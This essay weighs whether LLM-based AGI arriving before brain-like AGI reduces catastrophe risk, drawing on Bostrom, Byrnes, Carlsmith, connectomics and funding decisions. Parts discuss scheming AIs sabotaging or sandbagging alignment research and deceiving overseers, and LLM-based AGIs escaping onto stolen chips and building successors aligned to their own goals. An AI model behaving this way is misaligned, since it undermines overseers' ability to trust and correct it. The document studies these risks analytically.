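This could make the time between the two kinds of AGI very short. Suppose, as in the earlier race, that brain-like AGI has an arrival rate of 0.03 a year, an average wait of 33 years. If LLM-based AGI made the search ten times as fast, the average wait would fall to 3.3 years, and the chance of brain-like AGI arriving in the first year would rise from 3 to 26 per cent.

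Even then, a company whose AIs found the algorithm might not build an AGI with it right away. The company could keep the algorithm secret until they had worked out how to make it safe. It might also see little reason to build a brain-like AGI if its LLMs already did everything its customers wanted. What people and AIs did in those few years could matter a great deal.

### Two risky transitions instead of one

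In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered a similar question, whether it would be good for whole brain emulation to arrive before AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, he thought emulation would probably make the first transition safer. But a second transition, to AI, might come later, and he found it unclear whether the two together would be safer than going straight to AI.

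The same reasoning applies if LLM-based AGI takes the place of emulation and brain-like AGI takes the place of AI. Call the risk of catastrophe from LLM-based AGI *p*, and the risk from brain-like AGI afterwards *q*. People have to survive both, so:

total risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to brain-like AGI carries a 30 per cent risk and LLM-based AGI carries a 10 per cent risk. If the earlier AGI does nothing to make the later one safer, the total risk of building LLM-based AGI first is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 37 per cent. That is higher than the risk of going straight to brain-like AGI, even though LLM-based AGI is much safer on its own.

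If the later risk falls to 20 per cent, the total is 28 per cent, which is slightly better than going straight there. The two routes are equally risky when the later risk is about 22 per cent, because 0.9 × 0.778 = 0.70. In general, if *d* is the risk of going straight to brain-like AGI, the break-even point is:

*q* = (*d* − *p*)/(1 − *p*)

| Risk of going straight to brain-like AGI | Risk from LLM-based AGI | Later risk at which both routes are equal |
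|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 26.3% |
| 30% | 10% | 22.2% |
| 30% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 30% | 0% |
| 80% | 10% | 77.8% |
| 80% | 40% | 66.7% |

For people who think brain-like AGI is very dangerous and LLM-based AGI much less so, building LLM-based AGI first lowers the total risk even if it makes brain-like AGI only slightly safer. If they put the risk of going straight to brain-like AGI at 80 per cent and the risk from LLM-based AGI at 10 per cent, the later risk from brain-like AGI has to fall by only about two percentage points. But if LLM-based AGI is as dangerous as brain-like AGI, building it first can't reduce the total risk, however much it helps afterwards. Byrnes expects LLMs to lose most of their safety advantage on the way to AGI, so someone who shares his view would be nearer the equal-risk end of the table than the behaviour of today's chatbots suggests.

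Careful worlds are more likely to survive LLM-based AGI, so they make up a larger share of the worlds that go on to face brain-like AGI. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful, with a 2 per cent risk from LLM-based AGI and 10 per cent from brain-like AGI, or careless, with risks of 18 and 50 per cent. The average risks are still 10 and 30 per cent. But among worlds that survive LLM-based AGI, the average risk from brain-like AGI is 28 per cent even without any help from LLM-based AGI, which is still too high to break even.

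The formula also assumes that brain-like AGI always follows LLM-based AGI, and that nothing comparably dangerous follows brain-like AGI. If LLM-based AGI created at least a 26 per cent chance that people would never build brain-like AGI, the LLM path would break even at a later risk of 30 per cent, even if it didn't make brain-like AGI any safer.

Bostrom had several reasons to think the second transition, from emulations to AI, might be safer. Emulations would already be numerous and fast, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over them than over ordinary people. They might also be smarter than people, and an AI should be easier to control if its controllers are closer to it in intelligence. The group that built the emulations would also have a longer lead over its competitors, so it could develop AI without being rushed.

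Most of this could also apply to LLM-based AGI, but only if the AGI is on people's side. An emulation begins as a copy of someone's mind, yet Bostrom still worried that it might not inherit human values properly and that humans often aren't very nice. An LLM has only learned from what people wrote. LLM companies are also competing closely, so the leader might have little time to spare.

### Could the first AGI help align the second?

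The most valuable thing LLM-based AGI could do is work out how to give brain-like AGI good motives. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* develops a plan for using AI this way, as part of a broader strategy he calls "AI for AI safety". He wants people to start by building AIs that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that this is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. People might be able to build these AI researchers even if they could never align a superintelligence without help.

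The difficulty is knowing whether the AIs' research is any good. People can check the research itself or the process that produced it. Scientists usually have some reason to think a colleague was trying to get a paper right, but they may have no such reason with an AI. Carlsmith would therefore start with experimental work, which people are used to judging. AIs would do a vast amount of it, testing ways to supervise other AIs, read their internal workings and catch them scheming. People would then use those methods to check AIs doing more conceptual research, which can currently be tested only by thinking hard about whether an argument is right.

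Byrnes thinks AI-assisted alignment research is "pretty doomed" because an unaligned AI wouldn't care about solving the problem. He thinks it would at best want to impress people, who have often been impressed by alignment ideas that turned out to be wrong, and at worst try to deceive them. Carlsmith agrees that a scheming AI might sabotage its research or hold back its best work. But his plan doesn't need a perfectly aligned AI, because people would still check the research and the AI would only have to match human experts.

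Byrnes also thinks that by the time a brain-like AI could contribute to alignment research, it could very easily invent superintelligence, which would take only a bit more iteration, while alignment would still need difficult new ideas. This is a good argument against waiting for brain-like AIs to solve alignment. For anyone who thinks LLMs can reach AGI, it is also an argument for having LLM-based AGI first, since its help would be available before brain-like AIs existed. Byrnes supports getting help from LLMs but doesn't think they will ever be good enough to do research on their own.

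A bigger problem for Carlsmith's plan is that experiments on LLMs may not reveal much about brain-like AGI. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that brain-like AGI wouldn't pick up good behaviour by imitation. Until somebody knows the cortex's algorithm, designing a reward function for it is mostly conceptual work, the kind Carlsmith thinks is hardest to check. LLM-based AGIs could experiment on simpler reinforcement learning agents in the meantime. They could learn more if they found the algorithm and their owners let them study small versions of it before building a large one.

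They would also need to solve alignment before somebody built a dangerous system. Suppose that, without AI, people would find the cortex's algorithm in 30 years and a safe reward function in 40. If AI made both kinds of research ten times as fast, the algorithm would take three years and the reward function four. The algorithm would still come first, but by one year instead of ten. If the algorithm still took three years, AI would have to make alignment research more than 13 times as fast for the reward function to come first. If AI made alignment research only five times as fast, the reward function would take eight years and come five years after the algorithm.

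There are reasons to fear that alignment would fall behind. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* pointed out that companies can ultimately measure progress in AI capabilities by things like revenue, but must rely on fallible human judgement to decide whether an AI is aligned. Failed attempts to make AI more capable also usually do no lasting harm, so companies can try again. Carlsmith takes some comfort in companies having a commercial reason to get better at checking research, since research of all kinds can be hard to check. But he admits that this might happen too late. He also worries that companies won't put enough time, staff or computing power into alignment, and says he has no clever answer to that.

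His plan therefore still depends on people slowing AI down when necessary. Byrnes thinks governments couldn't do that for brain-like AGI because training one would take so little compute. If he is right, LLM-based AGI would have to find a solution quickly or help its owners stop everyone else from building a brain-like AGI, which would require an alarming amount of power.

### What else would change in between?

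Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that early changes from AI affect who has power and what tools people have when later changes come. It describes a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligence. This is close to what Byrnes expects. Forethought calls this path unusually perilous and suggests that people might avoid it by first speeding up other uses of AI, such as tools that help them coordinate or automate safety work.

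LLM-based AGI could change society a lot before brain-like AGI arrived. In one of Forethought's other scenarios, AI transforms the economy first. People might learn from experience how to manage autonomous AIs, and society might become richer, less corrupt and more willing to pay for safety. But the same changes might instead throw millions out of work, leave important decisions to a small elite and start wars. AI advisers could help people understand what was happening or mislead them. Forethought warns that governments may struggle to keep up with industry in this scenario. If AIs found the cortex's algorithm in three years instead of 30, governments would have only those three years to adapt.

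Security might improve faster, since LLMs could find and fix weaknesses in software. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that aligned AIs could protect the world by using up "free energy", meaning opportunities that a hostile AI could exploit, such as badly secured chips, profitable trades nobody has made, and people who haven't learned to resist manipulation. If aligned AIs had already taken or protected most of these, a hostile AI that arrived later would find it harder to gain power.

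Byrnes doubts this would work, because a much more capable AI would see opportunities that the others had missed. Even if mediocre AGIs had been in use worldwide for five years, he thinks a superintelligence could still outbid or crush them. This conflicts with Bostrom's expectation that the second transition would be less explosive. Who is right depends mostly on how capable LLM-based AGI was by then. If it had only reached the level of a good professional, Byrnes's view seems more plausible. If it was already superintelligent, brain-like AGI would have much less of an advantage, but people would already depend on the LLM-based superintelligence being friendly.

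More chips would probably make the later transition more dangerous. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom worried that better hardware would let people build AI by brute force without understanding it well. He also worried that it would help small projects, which are less likely to be careful, and leave less time to respond. If Byrnes is right that one small cluster could train a brain-like AGI, small projects wouldn't need the extra chips to build one. But an escaped brain-like AGI could use them to run more copies of itself. Byrnes expects enough chips for hundreds of millions of human-level AGIs, which he thinks makes it more plausible that they could soon manage without people. LLM companies would presumably keep adding chips for as long as LLM-based AGI was profitable.

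LLM-based AGIs might also get partly out of control without causing a catastrophe. AIs running on stolen chips could look for the cortex's algorithm themselves, and no company or government could simply tell them to stop. They would have some reason to be careful, since a more capable AI with different goals could threaten them too. Carlsmith notes that rogue AIs would probably have to solve the alignment problem for themselves eventually. But they would try to align the new AI with their own goals, which might not include keeping people alive.

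## Does brain research meant for safety also speed up brain-like AGI?

Some brain research meant for safety also speeds up brain-like AGI, and how much depends on what the researchers find. Learning where human compassion comes from would mainly help people who want to give an AGI good motives, while learning how the cortex learns would help anyone who wants to build a brain-like AGI, whatever the research was meant for. Researchers study both with the same microscopes and electrodes, so money given for one can easily speed up the other.

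### Bostrom's worry about brain emulation

Whole brain emulation appeals to people who worry about AI because a faithful copy of a decent person's brain should have that person's motives, without anyone having to design a reward function. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), Bostrom wrote that emulation would need very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. But he expected researchers to get cruder results first, such as an imperfect copy with a "distorted human-ish mind". He thought their work would probably contribute to neuromorphic AI even earlier. Neuromorphic AI borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a particular person, and it is close to what Byrnes calls brain-like AGI.

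In a 2017 comparison of routes to AGI, Daniel Eth noted that Bostrom considered the neuromorphic route less safe than either emulation or AI built from scratch. A neuromorphic system would be messier than one built from scratch, and so harder to align.

The spillover is likely because emulation is the harder task. An emulation has to preserve a person's memories, temperament and values, while someone building an AGI needs only the parts that make people intelligent and can replace any missing part with ordinary engineering. Suppose an emulation takes 20 separate advances, the first 12 of which are enough for a brain-like AGI, and a project has a 10 per cent chance of stalling at each one. Its chance of getting far enough for an AGI is 0.9¹², or 28 per cent, and its chance of finishing the emulation is 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent. More than half of the projects that got far enough to make an AGI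 possible would therefore never produce the emulation meant to justify them. Even when a project succeeded, others could use the first 12 advances to build an AGI before the emulation was finished.

Byrnes largely agrees with Bostrom. He thinks that by the time people understand the brain well enough to emulate it, they will already know enough to build a brain-like AGI, and somebody probably will. He also doesn't think they could skip the understanding and copy every detail, because simulating all the brain's parts would take far more computing power than copying its method.

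One critic of emulation research argues that it does harm by default until it almost completely succeeds. Researchers won't have enough data on living human brains, so they will be tempted to fill the gaps with machine learning, training the missing parts until the whole system works well. But it is much easier to train a system to be useful than to be human in the ways that matter. The result might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then gradually become something else. Each gap filled this way would make the system more capable and less human, and would show AI companies how to do the same.

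Some readers thought this exaggerated the danger. One pointed out that a sensible project would begin with flies and mice, and that an emulated mouse wouldn't take over the world. The critic answered that someone else could scale up the mouse's cortex. The same reader also noted that developers can already see every number inside an LLM and still don't understand how it thinks, so a detailed copy of a brain might not reveal its algorithm either. This second objection is stronger than the first, but it reduces the concern only if an AI company would need to understand the copied cortex before training it further.

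The benefits are also doubtful. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work and aren't obviously more trustworthy. It very roughly estimates that spending $100 million before AGI would reduce risk by about three in a million (0.3 basis points per billion dollars). Nearly all of that reduction comes from a scenario in which a worldwide moratorium on AI gives emulation time to mature.

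### Byrnes's rule for sorting research

In *Conclusion*, the last post of his series, which he revised in January 2026, Byrnes rates research programmes by his enthusiasm for them, giving up to five stars and one negative rating. He doesn't conclude that people should stop studying the brain.

| Research programme | Byrnes's rating |
|---|---|
| Working out how human social instincts operate | 5 stars |
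| Designing reward functions | 4 stars, or 5 if aimed at alignment |
| Checking his own claims about how the brain works | 3 stars |
| Working out the details of the brain's learning algorithms | −5 stars |

The last rating is so low because he wants the safety questions answered long before anyone can build a brain-like AGI.

Byrnes's sorting depends on distinguishing between how the brain learns from rewards and what it finds rewarding (its reward function). He thinks researchers can study the first question without answering much of the second. To find out how a rat learns, they need only one thing it likes and one thing it dislikes, such as cheese and electric shocks. They don't need to know why rats care for their young. His impression is that neuroscientists have written many thousands of papers on how the brain learns from rewards, and practically none directly about what the reward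 function is.

He also asks whether people would need a result to build AGI. If they would, somebody will find it before AGI arrives anyway, so a safety researcher who publishes it early mostly brings AGI closer. He complains that people often overlook this when they justify their work by saying that alignment will require it. That may well be true, but building a dangerous AGI will require it too. By contrast, someone could build a powerful learner without discovering the source of compassion, so researchers may not find it in time unless they look for it.

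This is a better test than asking whether a project's founders care about safety. By this test, work on motives can be useful even if it has some spillover, because it might not get done otherwise.

### Where the line blurs

The line between motives and learning is real, but research projects don't always stay on one side of it. Byrnes's own rating for checking his claims shows this. If he is wrong about how the cortex and the Steering Subsystem fit together, his safety work may be worthless, so someone ought to check. But he takes a star off because parts of that work come "uncomfortably close" to unravelling the learning algorithms. (He takes off another because he is, he admits, unjustifiably confident that he is right.)

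Some drives also make a learner more capable. Curiosity, one of the few ideas Byrnes thinks the small field of reward design has produced, is part of the reward function, but it may also help an AGI learn faster. Byrnes says work on rewards is almost entirely unnecessary for building AGI and usually no help, but curiosity may be an exception. A finding about the drive to explore could therefore speed up AGI much more than a finding about guilt.

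The critic of emulation research also worries that the safe part of the work might fail. If researchers avoid the core of how intelligence works, they may never understand how a mind keeps its values as it learns and changes itself. Byrnes replies that people hand the world to each new generation without solving this problem. They try to raise children with good dispositions but can't predict or control everything those children will decide. The critic thinks this comparison fails because children already share our values as humans, whereas an AGI's designers would have to create its values from scratch.

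I think Byrnes is right that designers wouldn't need to foresee every decision an AGI makes. But the critic's point about children is strong, and it suggests that designers may need to know quite a lot about the learning algorithm to tell whether a drive will do what they intend.

Researchers also move between the two kinds of work. Byrnes says that almost all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the parts of the brain that learn. A funder who brings more such people into neuroscience for safety can't be sure they will keep studying motives. Byrnes describes one researcher who left academic work on new AI methods for a safety training programme, then returned to the same kind of work, for a higher salary, at a non-profit nominally devoted to AGI safety.

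### What a map of the brain would reveal

Connectomics, the mapping of how neurons connect, is a good test of Byrnes's rule because the same map could show both the cortex and the drives. Researchers usually cut brain tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then check and correct the tracing, which takes much of the effort. A group at Princeton has mapped the whole brain of an adult fruit fly. Another project, MICrONS, mapped about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with more than 500 million connections, and recorded the activity of over 70,000 neurons in it.

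In 2023, Byrnes argued that better brain maps would do more good than harm. He thinks they would only slightly help people find the cortex's learning algorithm. A map of an adult cortex mostly shows what the animal has learned, much as the weights of a trained neural network do. It gives only indirect evidence of how the animal learned it. Neuroscientists have also published a vast literature on the cortex's structure, and he doubts that a complete map would add much that small studies have missed.

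He thinks maps would help far more with the hypothalamus and brainstem. These contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, each with its own function, such as tracking loneliness, rather than repeating one general design. He estimates that researchers carefully describe about ten more groups a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A map wouldn't identify the group that produces compassion, but it could show which groups have promising connections, so that researchers could study those first.

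The maps made so far are badly suited to this purpose. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne point out that the cubic-millimetre samples come from the cortex and leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality. They want new technology that could map entire mammalian brains, and hope the results would help in designing better reward functions. Payne works for E11 Bio, which is developing such technology. Its method gives each neuron a molecular "barcode" so that software can recognise it in every slice, which could remove much of the checking.

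Wiring alone may not be enough. Scientists have had the complete wiring of the worm *C. elegans* for decades and have still struggled to emulate it faithfully. Neurons also communicate through chemicals that don't follow the wiring, and a map may not show which neurons have receptors for them. Byrnes would therefore like maps that include these receptors. He would prefer maps of humans to maps of animals, because he suspects human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

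That makes timing a serious problem. In 2023, Byrnes thought it "not crazy" to hope for a complete primate map in the 2020s and a human one in the 2030s. A software engineer from the Princeton group replied that even a mouse map would probably take about a decade, and called that estimate somewhat optimistic. Byrnes has since talked about a basic human map in 2040, or in 2050 or later if money is short. He also thinks it slightly more likely than not that superintelligence will arrive within 20 years, so the map could easily come too late.

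### Is the map worth the risk?

Byrnes accepts that even his ideal mapping project might bring AGI a little closer, but he thinks the risk is low enough to be worth taking. The critic of emulation research is partly persuaded about connectomics but much less willing to accept AGI arriving sooner, because people have often wrongly claimed that their work would help safety more than capabilities.

A simple calculation shows where they differ. Call *g* the average reduction in the risk of catastrophe from what the project discovers, in percentage points. Call *t* the average number of years by which it brings AGI forward, and *v* the reduction in risk from each extra year of preparation. The project is worthwhile if:

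*g* > *v* × *t*

In the critic's deliberately rough example, a project raises the chance of solving alignment by 0.1 points but shortens a pause from 30 years to 28. If solving alignment removes the risk entirely, the project is worthwhile only if an extra year reduces the risk by less than 0.05 points. Hardly anyone who worries about AGI thinks an extra year helps so little. But if the project reduces the risk by 1 point and has a 5 per cent chance of bringing AGI forward by a year, *t* is 0.05, and the project is worthwhile unless an extra year reduces the risk by more than 20 points, which is implausible.

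So both can be right about their own examples. They disagree mainly about how much a map would reveal about the cortex, and recent investments suggest that Byrnes may be too confident about that. Flourish, which develops brain-inspired AI, has reportedly raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion (SiliconANGLE, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, 2026). It hopes to use connectomics to build a system that runs on 20 to 50 watts, not much more than a brain uses (Miller, *Flourish Lands $500 Million to Revolutionize AI with Neuroscience Research*, 2026).

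Flourish intends to use brain maps to find the algorithm, the purpose Byrnes expects them to serve badly. It hasn't shown that this will work, and its investors could be wrong. Byrnes estimates that the world spends about $150 million a year on AGI safety, and that well under 1 per cent of that goes to technical alignment work unrelated to LLMs. That is less than $1.5 million a year, so Flourish's one round of funding would pay for more than 300 years of such work. Even if a map were much more useful for understanding drives, far more people would be using it to look for the algorithm.

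### What the NeuroAI programme proposes

The most detailed plan for using neuroscience to make AI safer is *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, including Marblestone and Payne. It evaluates eight approaches. Several would build computer models of brains or parts of brains. Others would use recordings of brain activity to train AI, imitate how evolution prepared animals to learn, infer the brain's objectives, or apply neuroscientists' methods to the inside of an AI.

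An attacker can change a photograph in a way people can't see and make a good image-recognition system confidently label a chihuahua as a microwave. People don't make this mistake, so their visual systems may be doing something that AI could copy. One of Mineault and colleagues' more concrete ideas is to show animals many images, record how their neurons respond, and train a network to predict those responses. Researchers could then study the network, which is much easier to examine than a brain, and use what they learn to build safer AI.

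Although this research studies the cortex, it could speed up brain-like AGI only modestly. It copies what a visual system has learned to recognise, which doesn't necessarily reveal how the system learned. A drone that recognised objects more reliably would be more useful, including to an army, but would still be a long way from brain-like AGI. Neuroscientists also aren't close to fully explaining vision. By one well-known estimate, they still couldn't explain 85 per cent of what the primary visual cortex does, even though it is among the brain areas they understand best.

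Another proposal, to infer the brain's loss and reward functions, includes research on both sides of Byrnes's line. A loss function measures the errors that a learning system tries to reduce, such as bad predictions of what it will see next. If researchers found the cortex's loss function, they would have part of its learning algorithm, which is the kind of research Byrnes rates lowest. He most wants them to find the reward function. A grant for this proposal could therefore pay for both kinds of research.

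Mineault and colleagues say that the goal of neuroscience-inspired AI has historically been to increase capabilities, and they warn that some ways of copying the brain could increase risk. They recommend copying only the good features of the human mind, and they prefer approaches that improve safety "while not drastically increasing capability".

That leaves room for projects that increase capability quite a bit but not drastically, and a preference is easier to overrule than a ban. Among the large projects they recommend for the next seven years is a simulation of the entire mouse cortex that models each neuron as a single point. Byrnes's argument that a map of the cortex reveals little about learning is less reassuring here, because researchers could run a simulation, change it and see what happened. If the simulation included the rules by which connections change, it would be a very good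 place to look for the algorithm.

They also want better tools for recording the electrical activity of neurons. The capacity of these tools currently doubles about every 5.2 years, and they think enough money and effort could cut the doubling time to two years. Capacity would then grow 32-fold over a decade instead of nearly fourfold. The new electrodes would work in the cortex as well as the brainstem, and most buyers would presumably use them on whatever they were already studying.

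The proposal to apply neuroscience to AI seems least likely to speed up brain-like AGI. It would use what neuroscientists know about interpreting complicated networks to study AI, which doesn't require anyone to work out how the cortex learns. But Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers may have already adopted many of the useful methods, so the proposal's benefits may be smaller too.

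### Publishing or withholding the results

Astera plans to be open, and Tsao's neuroscience group will share its research only outside traditional journals. Astera says this should push the group to produce results faster and in more useful forms, and to show the whole scientific process. The *Forbes* article *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* gives a more practical reason. Astera can't match the salaries at OpenAI and the big technology companies, but a promise of open publication may attract researchers who care about the mission. OpenAI once made a similar promise but dropped it as it needed more money and faced more competition.

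These are good reasons for openness in most of science. But Tsao's group also intends its findings to shape Astera's AI designs, and wants to make its results easier for AI systems to use to make discoveries. If LLMs become good researchers, having results in that form would help them find the cortex's algorithm, no matter who was running them.

Astera's AI team has more freedom than this suggests. Its *Neuro-AI* page describes the staff as under no pressure to publish results, so that they can take on long, difficult problems. This isn't a promise of secrecy, but a team whose funding doesn't depend on publications could withhold a dangerous finding more easily than a university laboratory could.

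Byrnes, himself a research fellow at Astera, would decide case by case. He publishes his work on social drives, and thinks people should accept some risk of speeding up AGI, though only for a large benefit to alignment. He says a researcher who refused to take any risk could never publish anything about alignment. He is much more critical of people who publish new learning methods.

His own series might help someone build a brain-like AGI, because several of its posts set out a theory of how the brain's parts work together. The theory leaves out the details of the learning algorithm, so it probably reveals much less than a working program would. But he can't explain why the reward function matters without saying something about the system it trains.

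The critic of emulation research favors publishing less. He co-wrote a well-known paper on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that haven't yet been proved, and now thinks it probably shouldn't have been published. He hopes that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay AGI significantly by making people reluctant to share such work. Byrnes thinks this is extraordinarily unlikely, because most people who accept restrictions on AI want them only for systems they think are about to become dangerous.

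Secrecy has drawbacks too. Flourish has investors to repay, so it may well keep its discoveries to itself, but that would protect its profits without making its AI safer. Outsiders would also be less likely to notice if Flourish was close to building AGI. And if safety researchers kept their findings about human drives secret, companies building brain-like systems would be less likely to use them.

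The case for caution about publishing is much stronger for the learning algorithm than for the drives. A group that withholds an algorithm can still publish it later, but publication can't be undone. The choice is harder for brain maps, because one dataset may contain information about both. A project could release maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem first and withhold the cortex map while others examined what it might reveal. If Byrnes is right about maps, this would delay some ordinary neuroscience for very little gain in safety. If Flourish is right, it would temporarily withhold one of the most useful clues to the algorithm.

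## What should a funder or researcher do while the answer is unknown?

People who don't know which path is safer shouldn't try to speed up either one, partly because faster research leaves less time to prepare, which can easily matter more than which kind of AGI comes first. They would do better to put most of their money or effort into safety work that both paths need, and some into finding out which path is safer.

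### What steering is worth

A project that changes which path comes first usually changes the date too, so its effect on the risk of catastrophe has two parts:

change in risk = (*p* × *d*) − (*v* × *t*)

Here *p* is the change in the chance that brain-like AGI comes first, and *d* is how much higher the risk is if it does. *t* is how many years the project delays AGI, and *v* is how much each extra year of preparation lowers the risk. *d* has to cover everything that follows, including any brain-like AGI that people build after an LLM-based one.

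In the simple race between the paths, slowing brain-like research by a fifth cut its chance of coming first by 2.9 percentage points, and speeding it up by a fifth raised that chance by 2.7. Leaving timing aside, suppose purely for illustration that a funder thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that brain-like AGI is 20 points riskier than LLM-based AGI, and a 40 per cent chance that it is 10 points safer. The table shows the resulting change in risk in percentage points.

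| Choice | If brain-like AGI is riskier (60%) | If it is safer (40%) | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow brain-like research now | −0.58 | +0.29 | −0.23 |
| Speed it up now | +0.54 | −0.27 | +0.22 |
| Find out which is riskier, then choose | −0.58 | −0.27 | −0.46 |

If the catastrophe would kill everyone, reducing its probability by 0.23 percentage points would save about 19 million lives on average. Finding out which path is safer before acting is worth twice as much, because the funder then never slows down the safer path by mistake.

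That assumes a perfect study, and a less reliable one is worth much less. If the study is right four times out of five, doing it first lowers the risk by 0.28 points, only slightly more than acting at once. If it is right three times out of four, it is worth nothing, because the funder should do at least as well by slowing brain-like research whatever the study finds.

Waiting can also reduce the project's effect. Suppose the study takes so long that the project can have only half its effect afterwards. Even with a perfect study, waiting then lowers the risk by 0.228 points, while slowing brain-like research now lowers it by 0.232, so the funder should act now. But if the chance that brain-like AGI is riskier were 59 per cent instead of 60, waiting would be slightly better (0.226 against 0.223), and nobody can estimate that chance so precisely. The choice between slowing and speeding is less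 sensitive to the estimate, since the chance would have to fall below a third to reverse it.

Timing can matter as much as which kind of AGI comes first. Slowing brain-like research by a fifth delays AGI by about two months on average. If a year of preparation lowers the risk by 1 point, that delay lowers it by 0.19 points, nearly as large an effect as the change in order has. If a year lowers the risk by more than about 1.5 points, the funder doesn't need the study, because they should slow brain-like research even if brain-like AGI is safer.

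Most funders, though, can pay for more of the research but can't slow it. Paying for more helps only if brain-like AGI is safer. Based on the numbers in the table, these funders should keep their money until the answer is known.

Nielsen worries that funders who pay for supposedly protective technology could create more problems than they solve. He recommends regularly re-evaluating each line of work, using independent judgements from people with varied backgrounds, and wonders whether prediction markets could help. His advice seems especially sensible for a funder whose staff all came to the field through the same few arguments.

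### When one optimist decides for everyone

A funder who still finds a project worth backing should ask how many others could have backed it and chose not to. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes what goes wrong when any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody. Even if they all want what is best, each will misjudge the step's value a little, and the one who overrates it most will go ahead. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia before Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, did so for the hunting in 1859. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

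In their model, *N* people each estimate the value of a step whose true value is *V*. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that a person's error is below *x*, then:

P(at least one goes ahead) = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

Suppose nobody is selfish or biased towards action, the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the step is harmful, with a value of −1. One person acting alone would take it 16 per cent of the time. The chance that somebody takes it is about 50 per cent with four people and 82 per cent with ten.

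People can correct for this by assuming that everyone else has looked at the project and said no, then asking whether it still seems worthwhile. In one version of the model, where steps are as likely to be good as bad, one of two people able to act should do so only if they estimate the step's value at above 0.54. With four people, the threshold is 1. A majority vote also works well. Even letting the tallest person decide is much better than letting everyone act alone, because height is unrelated to optimism. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* argues that the curse mainly affects people who don't allow for it, although people often think it affects anyone able to act alone.

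The curse applies most clearly to publishing the cortex's algorithm, since one paper would be enough to reveal it and nobody could take it back. Something similar happened in 1939, when the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction. He kept quiet at first, as other scientists may have done. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and this started Britain's bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

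Funding fits the model less neatly, because grants add up and a donor can stop paying. But one billionaire who expects brain-inspired AI to be safer can still enlarge the field, as Jed McCaleb is doing at Astera, regardless of what more worried people think. His willingness to pay is therefore little evidence of what most informed people would choose, though this doesn't show that he is wrong.

A vote wouldn't necessarily fix that. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among people able to take a step leaves out anyone who never acquired the ability because they thought the step was a bad idea. That is a serious problem here because people who fear brain-like AGI have good reason not to work on the cortex, so a poll of those who might find the algorithm would mostly reach enthusiasts.

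The curse that makes dangerous research too easy to start also makes a worthwhile pause too hard to agree on when everyone has to consent. If five companies had to sign a pact to slow LLMs, and the pact was as good as the harmful step was bad, there would be a 58 per cent chance that at least one would misjudge it and refuse. Real companies also have profits to protect, which gives them another reason to refuse.

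Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support their advice to conform, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this admission. Many advances came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved, and most of Daniel Ellsberg's peers would presumably have voted against leaking the Pentagon Papers. Bostrom and colleagues respond to this objection that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that scientists, who now win prizes for being first, no longer defer to authority as they once did. This seems right for research on the cortex, where people build careers by publishing early. Their advice also doesn't require anyone to keep an unpopular opinion to themselves. They summarize one version of it as "comply in action, defy in thought".

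### When the arguments don't cancel out

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves raises a more basic doubt about whether people can judge the long-run effects of their actions at all. Helping an old lady across the road delays a few strangers by seconds. That changes which children they conceive, and one of those children's descendants might become a murderous dictator. But walking past her could just as plausibly lead to the same result. Greaves argues that we should give the two possibilities equal probability, so they don't affect which action is better in expectation.

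She is more troubled by cases where people have specific reasons on each side and no agreed way to weigh them. Charity evaluators who recommend bednets against malaria mostly count the young children's lives the nets save. Saving those lives also affects the size of the population, and there are reasonable arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Unlike the stories about the dictator, these arguments aren't symmetrical, so there is no reason to treat the odds as 50–50.

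Steering AGI is one of these troubling cases. Brain-like AGI might arrive suddenly with inhuman motives, or it might let programmers write good motives directly into the code. These considerations are so different that it is hard to say why the probability that steering would help should be 60 per cent rather than 45.

Greaves explores one response, keeping a range of probabilities. Say a funder thinks anything from 20 to 70 per cent is reasonable for the chance that brain-like AGI is riskier. Ignoring timing again, slowing brain-like research would lower the risk by 0.32 points if the chance is 70 per cent and raise it by 0.12 points if it is 20 per cent.

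What the funder should do then depends on the rule for handling a range of probabilities. A liberal rule permits any option unless some other option is better at every probability in the range, so the funder may slow the research, speed it up or leave it alone. A strict rule permits an option only if no other option is better at any probability in the range, which rules out all three. On the account Greaves finds most promising, it is indeterminate whether slowing the research is permissible, which would explain why people find such decisions uncomfortable.

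However, a funder whose range ran from 40 to 70 per cent would not have this difficulty, because slowing is the better option at every figure in that range. Cluelessness is a problem here only for people who can't rule out figures below a third. A free, accurate study would be the best choice across the wider range as well, lowering the risk by 0.33 points at one end and 0.49 at the other.

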